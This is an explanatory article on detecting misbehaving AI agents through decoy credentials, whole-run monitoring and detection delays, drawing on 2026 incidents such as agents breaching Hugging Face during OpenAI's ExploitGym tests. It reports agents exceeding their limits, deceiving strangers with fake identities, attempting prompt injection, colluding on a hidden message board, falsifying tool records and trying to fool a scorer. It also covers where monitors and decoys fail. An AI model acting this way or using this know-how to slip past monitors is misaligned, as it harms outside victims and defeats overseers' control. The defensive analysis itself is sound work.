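Agents can still learn a lot from small traces. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that, despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can do this might also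 notice that no script mentions `BACKUP_ACCESS_KEY`, or that the key's name doesn't follow the style of the keys around it.

### Decoys made to fit the organisation

One response is to make decoys that fit in better. Weinberg's PHANTOM generates them from a profile of the organisation, including its domain, services, databases, cloud region and teams. For a payments company with the domain payflow.io, a template might produce a cloud key for a user called "admin", while PHANTOM might name the user `payflow_payments_api_deploy`. It would take database and server names from the same profile.

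Weinberg made 32 decoys this way and 32 from templates, covering eight types of credential and four sample organisations. A program then gave each decoy a believability score, *B*:

*B = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × fit + 0.2 × statistics + 0.3 × acceptance*

Each component runs from 0 to 1. "Format" measures whether the credential has the right structure, and "fit" measures how well it matches the organisation. "Statistics" compares the randomness of its values with that of real credentials. "Acceptance" is meant to represent the share of human experts who would believe it is real. PHANTOM's decoys averaged 0.778 and the templates 0.576. Weinberg also simulated three scanners that look for signs of a fake, and estimated that they would flag 13% of PHANTOM's decoys and 39% of the templates.

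These results are much weaker than they look, because a formula produced the acceptance scores and no human expert judged the decoys. More than half of the formula's weight is on fit. The human acceptance rate in the abstract, which rose from 6.2% to 100%, is only the share of decoys that scored at least 0.65, the threshold at which Weinberg counts a decoy as fooling a human reviewer.

The fit score rises when a decoy contains the organisation's own names, which PHANTOM inserts. One of the simulated scanners looks for the same names, and another looks for generic phrases that PHANTOM avoids. The experiment therefore mostly confirms that PHANTOM works as designed. The relevant test would give an agent a mix of real credentials and decoys and count how often it told them apart, but Weinberg did not test any agents.

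PHANTOM also makes up the key itself. To get an alarm when the key is used, an operator would have to replace it with one that the cloud service recognises, like the decoy in the build repair, and use PHANTOM's method only for the names around it.

A more convincing decoy can also cause more false alarms. No build needs a key called `BACKUP_ACCESS_KEY`, but an honest agent working on the payments service might well try `payflow_payments_api_deploy`, because its name suggests it is for that job. Such a decoy would fool more misbehaving agents, so its silence would be more reassuring, but an alarm would be weaker evidence of misbehaviour. A sensible compromise is to copy the organisation's naming style but name a service that doesn't exist, so that no real task calls for the key.

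A convincing canary doesn't help if its alarm fails. In tests from November 2026 by the security company Irregular, agents with limited safeguards got past a text-matching tripwire in 107 of 120 runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data*. Operators should therefore have at least one alarm that doesn't rely on matching text, such as a cloud service's record of attempts to use a decoy key.

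### Harm done with granted permissions

Even a perfect decoy will not fire if the agent can do harm with access it already has. In one such case, on 28 July 2026, AISI detected unusual data transfers leaving its systems and traced them to an evaluation in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the institute's account. AISI had run the challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

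*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes examples of such behaviour. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to win over its maintainer. It also sent people messages and files to persuade them, or their coding tools, to run malicious code, and tried prompt injection against other AI systems. A different agent left public messages offering to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge. Other agents found the messages and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

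AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they could reach these people without escaping a sandbox. A decoy key on the test machine would have detected none of this unless an agent had also gone looking for credentials.

The rate of 10 runs in 122 (8%) is weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work. AISI had switched off the safeguards that block hacking, the task was nearly impossible, and nobody had told the agents to keep off the open internet or avoid deceiving people. AISI is also unsure whether the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and it believes that no real-world harm resulted. Still, the 10 runs are good evidence that an agent can take seriously unauthorised actions without going near the places where an operator would normally put a decoy.

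The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, lists several similar cases from 2026. It concludes that in most of them the agent used network access that somebody had given it on purpose or left open by mistake, rather than escaping a sandbox. In one case, a consumer's agent for booking gym classes noticed that the gym's booking service did not check who was allowed to cancel a reservation. Without being prompted, it cancelled a stranger's place.

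An operator can respond by putting decoys where the feared misbehaviour would happen. The gym could add a reservation for a member who doesn't exist, much like the hospital's fake patient. This would have caught the booking agent only if the agent had picked the fake member. The gym would also have had to foresee the problem, in which case it would have done better to fix the missing check.

Anticipating what agents will do is likely to become harder as they improve. Anthropic says that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. A comment in the forum discussion *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots* suggests that the most dangerous agents may never need what decoys offer because they have found better ways to reach their goals, but concludes that decoys are still worth having.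 That seems right, since decoys are cheap and less careful agents will still touch them. But an untouched decoy is only weak evidence that the most capable agents are behaving well.

### What analysis of the whole run could cover

Analysis of the whole run doesn't depend on the agent touching anything in particular. AISI catalogued the 19 actions afterwards, so it evidently had enough evidence to recognise them, but it had not built its monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran. A language-model judge reading each run in progress could plausibly have flagged an agent that was inventing identities to deceive a stranger.

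If the judge had received only the agents' instructions, which did not rule out deceiving people, it might have treated the deception as a clever way to solve the challenge. The monitor's instructions should therefore set out the limits of the task even when the agent's do not. A monitor would also have to compare runs to find the collaboration between the agents that shared accounts, because one agent left the message and others acted on it.

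The gym case would have been easy to detect, because the agent wrote in its log that the service had no authorisation checks and that it had tested this on the person at the top of the waiting list. Without that note, a reviewer would have needed a record of whose reservation the agent had cancelled. Without the note, and if the booking service had returned only a reservation number, the trace would have shown an ordinary, successful cancellation.

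The table below compares the two methods on these and some other cases. In every case, the only decoy is a key in the credentials file, and the operator has a complete trace of the run.

| What the agent does | Decoy key | Analysis of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| sends the whole credentials file to a stranger | fires if the stranger tries the decoy | can connect the file read to the upload |
| sends only the real key named in the build settings | silent | can connect the file read to the upload |
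| invents identities to get malicious code accepted | silent | can flag it if the monitor knows the limits of the task |
| cancels a stranger's reservation | silent | can flag it if the trace shows whose reservation it was |
| hides a deliberate weakness in code that the developer requested | silent | may be unable to tell it from an honest mistake |

In the last case, the agent has permission to write the code, and each edit may look like normal work. A thorough review of the finished code might find the weakness, but it could not show that the agent put it there on purpose. Neither method covers actions that are wrong because of something outside the record, such as a customer's instruction by telephone not to share their data. If the agent sends that customer's data to a regular supplier, the run may look the same as if the customer had agreed. Both methods can also miss slow leaks spread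 across separate sessions.

"Could cover" is also a generous standard, because a detector may flag a bad run along with thousands of false alarms, or only after the harm is done. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said after the AISI incident that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough". AISI now plans to grant internet access only when a test needs it, and to block out-of-scope actions as they happen. Removing access that a task doesn't need is the best protection against misuse of granted permissions, because it works even against misuse that nobody foresaw.

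### How much a quiet period is worth

Silence is still some evidence that a run was harmless, and a company can calculate how much. Suppose that ten runs in 100,000 involve misbehaviour and that decoys catch 54% of them, as in the earlier example with four real keys and six decoys. If a run raises no alarm, the chance that it was bad falls from 10 in 100,000 to about 4.6 in 100,000. The company learns only a little from this, since the run was very probably harmless to begin with.

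A long quiet period is more informative. Suppose the company completes 100,000 runs without one alarm. If decoys really caught an average of three bad runs in every 100,000, a stretch with no alarms would happen only about 5% of the time. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the average is below three. Dividing three by the share of bad runs that decoys catch gives an upper limit on the number of bad runs:

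| Share of bad runs that decoys catch | Upper limit on bad runs in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 54% | about 6 |
| 27% | about 11 |
| 2.6% | about 115 |
| 0% | none |

The 27% row would apply if half of all misbehaviour used only granted permissions and decoys caught 54% of the rest. The 2.6% row corresponds to an agent that opens one unneeded item at random on a network like Tracebit's. In the last row, "none" means there is no upper limit, because decoys that never catch a kind of misbehaviour will be silent however common it is.

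All four rows describe the same quiet 100,000 runs, so the company cannot interpret the silence until it has estimated how often its decoys catch misbehaviour. That rate will differ between kinds of misbehaviour, so the company should calculate a separate upper limit on the number of incidents of each kind. If tests show that its decoys catch 54% of credential thefts, it can report that there were probably no more than six such thefts in 100,000 runs. Those tests would not support the same claim about agents deceiving strangers over an internet connection they had permission to use.

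## How long misbehaviour went unnoticed in the incidents of 2026

A period without alerts may also mean that misbehaviour has occurred but has not yet been detected. In 2026, AI companies disclosed incidents in which their agents had acted without authorisation against outside organisations. In the three incidents described below, the company running the agents took between nine days and several months to find out.

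### Four intervals between the action and the stop

Detection delay is the time between an unauthorised action and the moment somebody responsible learns of it. It has three parts: the time for an instrument to record a signal left by the action, for a system to turn that signal into an alarm, and for a person to read the alarm. The person then needs time to stop the agent or limit the damage. This response time is not part of the detection delay, but the agent can go on doing harm during it.

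The table applies this to the decoy key in the build repair. It assumes the cloud service's record takes ten minutes to reach the monitoring service, and the later times are invented.

| Interval | Starts | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action to signal | 10:45:33, the agent copies the keys | 10:55:00, somebody outside tries the decoy | 9 min 27 s |
| Signal to alarm | 10:55:00 | 11:05:00, the monitoring service raises the alarm | 10 min |
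| Alarm to human | 11:05:00 | 11:09:00, the engineer on call reads it | 4 min |
| Human to stop | 11:09:00 | 11:20:00, the engineer has cancelled the real keys and ended the run | 11 min |

Detection takes about 23 minutes, and the engineer has everything under control after about 34 minutes. At roughly half a minute per step, the agent would have reached about step 280 by then.

Each interval needs its own remedy. An alarm that fires when the agent reads a decoy shortens the first, and a trigger on the local machine shortens the second. Shortening the third requires someone on call, and shortening the fourth requires that person to have the authority to end a run. An inference hook that denies the agent's next request stops the agent without waiting for the last two intervals, though somebody still has to cancel the keys. Shortening one interval achieves little if another is much longer.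 An alarm that takes one minute instead of ten hardly helps if the engineer is asleep until morning.

### From the alarm to the rest of the run

The engineer knows from the alarm that it went off at 11:05, and from the registry that the file involved is `credentials.env` on the build machine. The engineer can then use the kernel recorder's entries and records 530 and 577 to identify the run that took the keys.

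The engineer can now read the trace backwards from step 212 to look for the cause, such as a documentation page with a planted instruction, and forwards to see what else the agent read, sent or changed. Suppose the agent had also saved the planted instruction to its memory at step 236. The trace would show this, but the decoy's alarm would not. Cancelling the keys would not remove the saved instruction, so the agent might steal the new keys during its next repair.

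If the company has kept the traces of other runs, the engineer can also search them for the same page and for the address 203.0.113.9. This may uncover thefts in which the outsider never tried a decoy.

All this assumes that the company that receives the alarm also holds the trace. When an agent attacks another organisation, the victim may receive the alarm while the agent's operator holds the trace.

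### Three incidents and their dates

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. Some reached the internet anyway, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

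Anthropic's incidents also happened in tests. The company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found that its models had breached three organisations, with the earliest breach in April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July and that the tests had been misconfigured.

The third case concerns the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident happened on 18 June, OpenAI knew of it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September.

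| Incident | When it happened | Who learned of it, and how | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by correlating its own security signals | at most about two and a half days |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | OpenAI, while investigating an alert about something else | nine days (20 July) |
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | earliest in April | Anthropic, by reviewing past runs | at most about four months |
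| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in August | 44 to 74 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | the Australian government, when told on 10 September | 84 days |

The figure for Anthropic is an upper limit because the company must have found the breaches before it announced them. Its review also gives a rough idea of how rare such events are. If each breach came from a single run, one run in 47,000 led to a breach, about a fifth of the 0.01% base rate assumed in the earlier examples. But several runs may have contributed to each breach, and this rate leaves out less serious misbehaviour.

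In the Medicare case, unlike the build repair, there was a further delay of between 10 and 40 days from when OpenAI knew of the problem to when the government did. An affected organisation cannot check its records or cancel anything until it hears of the problem, so the delay that mattered for the government was the full 84 days.

### Signals that did not stop the agents

OpenAI's nine days count only from the break-in at Hugging Face. Its agents had been acting outside their limits for about two months by then, and some of its staff had noticed. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes three later alerts:

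| Date (UTC) | Signal | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | a security tool detected scanning inside the research network | traced it to ExploitGym and the agents' message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | an alert, after the agents' activity had made an internal service unavailable | found that the service was compromised, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
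| 19 July, 12:03 | the security tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | began stopping the runs at 17:37; found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Detection worked on 27 June. An instrument recorded the activity, an alarm went off, and people investigated and understood roughly what was happening. The failure came in the fourth interval, when they decided to let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The second description fits 27 June better, and a more sensitive detector would not have helped.

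The detection delay for the message board depends on who counts as "somebody responsible". The on-call staff knew of the board in June. OpenAI says that even after the alert of 5 July, the leaders in charge of detection and response did not know about the board or grasp the significance of the agents' communication. The delay was about six weeks from the board's first message on 12 May if the on-call staff count, and longer if only the leaders do. A company should probably measure the delay until the first person who can order a stop is alerted, because an alarm has no effect until it reaches such a person.

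On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alarm and the stop. During that time, agents read 956 secrets from an OpenAI store, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm, and created a new administrator account. Responders did not delete that account until just before 1 a.m. the next day. Stopping the models completely took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all workloads using the family of research models mainly responsible, but it then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July.

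Hugging Face also had trouble turning signals into an alarm. The agents first extracted data from its systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and their last recorded action there was at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut off their access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to a language model that sorts through security data and to the correlation of the signals it picked out. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that, according to the company's later timeline, several layers of security produced signals during the attack, but nothing combined them or raised their priority in time. Both accounts can be true if the signals were correlated late.

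By 13 July, Hugging Face knew that an intruder had been in its systems but did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not know what the agents had done. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and that OpenAI then realised both companies were investigating the same incident.

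The stolen credentials linked the victim's records to the operator's because the same strings appeared in both, as a decoy's value does in the build repair. But they were real keys, and nobody had set them to raise an alarm.

A canary token might have revealed the attack sooner, but this is conjecture. The agents collected many credentials from Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and tested several within hours, so they might well have tried a decoy key left in the same place. Its alarm could still have been lost among the other signals that weekend, so a decoy would probably have helped only if its alarm had gone directly to a person. A guess about the Anthropic and Medicare cases would have even less basis, as the answer would depend on what the agents touched and whether anyone could have put a decoy there.

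### What the records showed and what was missing

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions came from the agents' own logs on an outside code sandbox, according to the extract in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Analysts had to recover the encoding key to find the rest.

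Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to an open model on its own machines, and it says the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. A company that plans to investigate its agents' trajectories with a language model should check beforehand that the model will not refuse to process them.

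These records let Hugging Face determine the extent of the damage. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests. The records were less useful for explaining why the agents attacked. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

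Wijk and colleagues relied mainly on a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, which included the agents' written reasoning. They traced messages on the board to the agents that wrote and read them, and so learned who had assigned work to whom. No single transcript would have shown this, just as no single line of the request log shows the theft in the build repair.

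To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The gaps are instructive:

- The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for single actions. The investigators had to reconstruct those times, and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved.
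- Most transcripts lacked small pieces, partly because resets of the agents' working environments had erased recent activity.
- Some agents communicated elsewhere, for example through files on outside services.
- At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool calls. In one of them, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST", because the agent had arranged for a different command to run.

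The falsified calls the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. More skilful falsification would have been harder to notice, so the investigators could not rule it out. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs provided to its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless OpenAI was referring to a different set of attempts or logs. A separate kernel record of the commands that actually ran would have helped settle this.

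The copy of the message board has a similar weakness, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights on the machines that held the board. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed it much, but an hourly copy on a machine the agents could not reach would have left less doubt.

There was too much for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI, used about $400,000 worth of computing on AI agents that did most of the reading. The agents made mistakes that took some time to notice, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

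### What carries over to deployed agents

The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents happened during tests, and some of the earlier misbehaviour at OpenAI happened during training. The dates of the Medicare incident do not establish whether it happened during a test, training or ordinary use, so the incident is evidence about notification delays but not about how deployed agents behave.

The misbehaviour is probably less frequent in deployed products. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with its products' harness and standing instructions. This result is preliminary and comes from the company that sells those products, but it is consistent with Anthropic's Siren test, where explicit rules also reduced misbehaviour.

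The circumstances that led to the misbehaviour are more likely to recur. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Deployed agents also face impossible tasks when a file is missing or a password has expired. An operator with limited review time could therefore start with long runs that have made no progress.

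The delays could be shorter or longer in deployment. A deployed agent usually has more safeguards, and its user may be watching. But OpenAI could give investigators more than a thousand transcripts of its own tests, while a company that uses a commercial agent with default telemetry settings may have only tool names and times. That company would find it much harder to learn what happened, even if it was alerted promptly.

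### Changes in monitoring

OpenAI's largest change has been to its trajectory analysis. It had used its monitors, which read agents' reasoning and actions, mainly for internal coding work and not for research runs like those in ExploitGym. It is now extending them to every workload in which a model has tools, including training and tests. The monitors look for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards.

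OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds, and tools to halt every run of a given type at once.

The new rule about pausing addresses the failure of 27 June most directly. Staff let the run continue that day because they saw no need to stop it, whereas the rule makes doubt a reason to pause. With faster paging alone, the same people would have made the same decision sooner.

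OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this claim after it knew what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate. The tests in July involved tens of thousands of agents. With 20,000 runs, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce 20 false alarms, and staff who keep pausing harmless tests may start to dismiss alarms too quickly. The monitors also depend partly on the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI reported in September that this reasoning had become less reliable for monitoring.

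This is why the other additions also matter. OpenAI is installing more sensors on the machines that run its agents. These should record what the agents do, regardless of what they write about it. It is also adding what it calls "deception-based tripwires", presumably decoys of some kind, and automatic probes that regularly test whether its controls work.

After the July attack, which took place largely over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change would not have been enough in July, because the signals had not received a high enough priority. The company says it has also improved detection, but its disclosure does not explain how.

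Anthropic's automatic check ends a test when a model tries to escape its environment, without waiting for anyone to read the alarm. This can cut the time between alarm and stop to almost nothing, but only for behaviour the check detects. A review of past runs uncovered the three breaches, so such reviews remain useful for whatever the check misses. If a company reviews its past runs every month, a breach that its alarms miss but the review can detect should stay hidden for at most about a month, plus the time the review takes.
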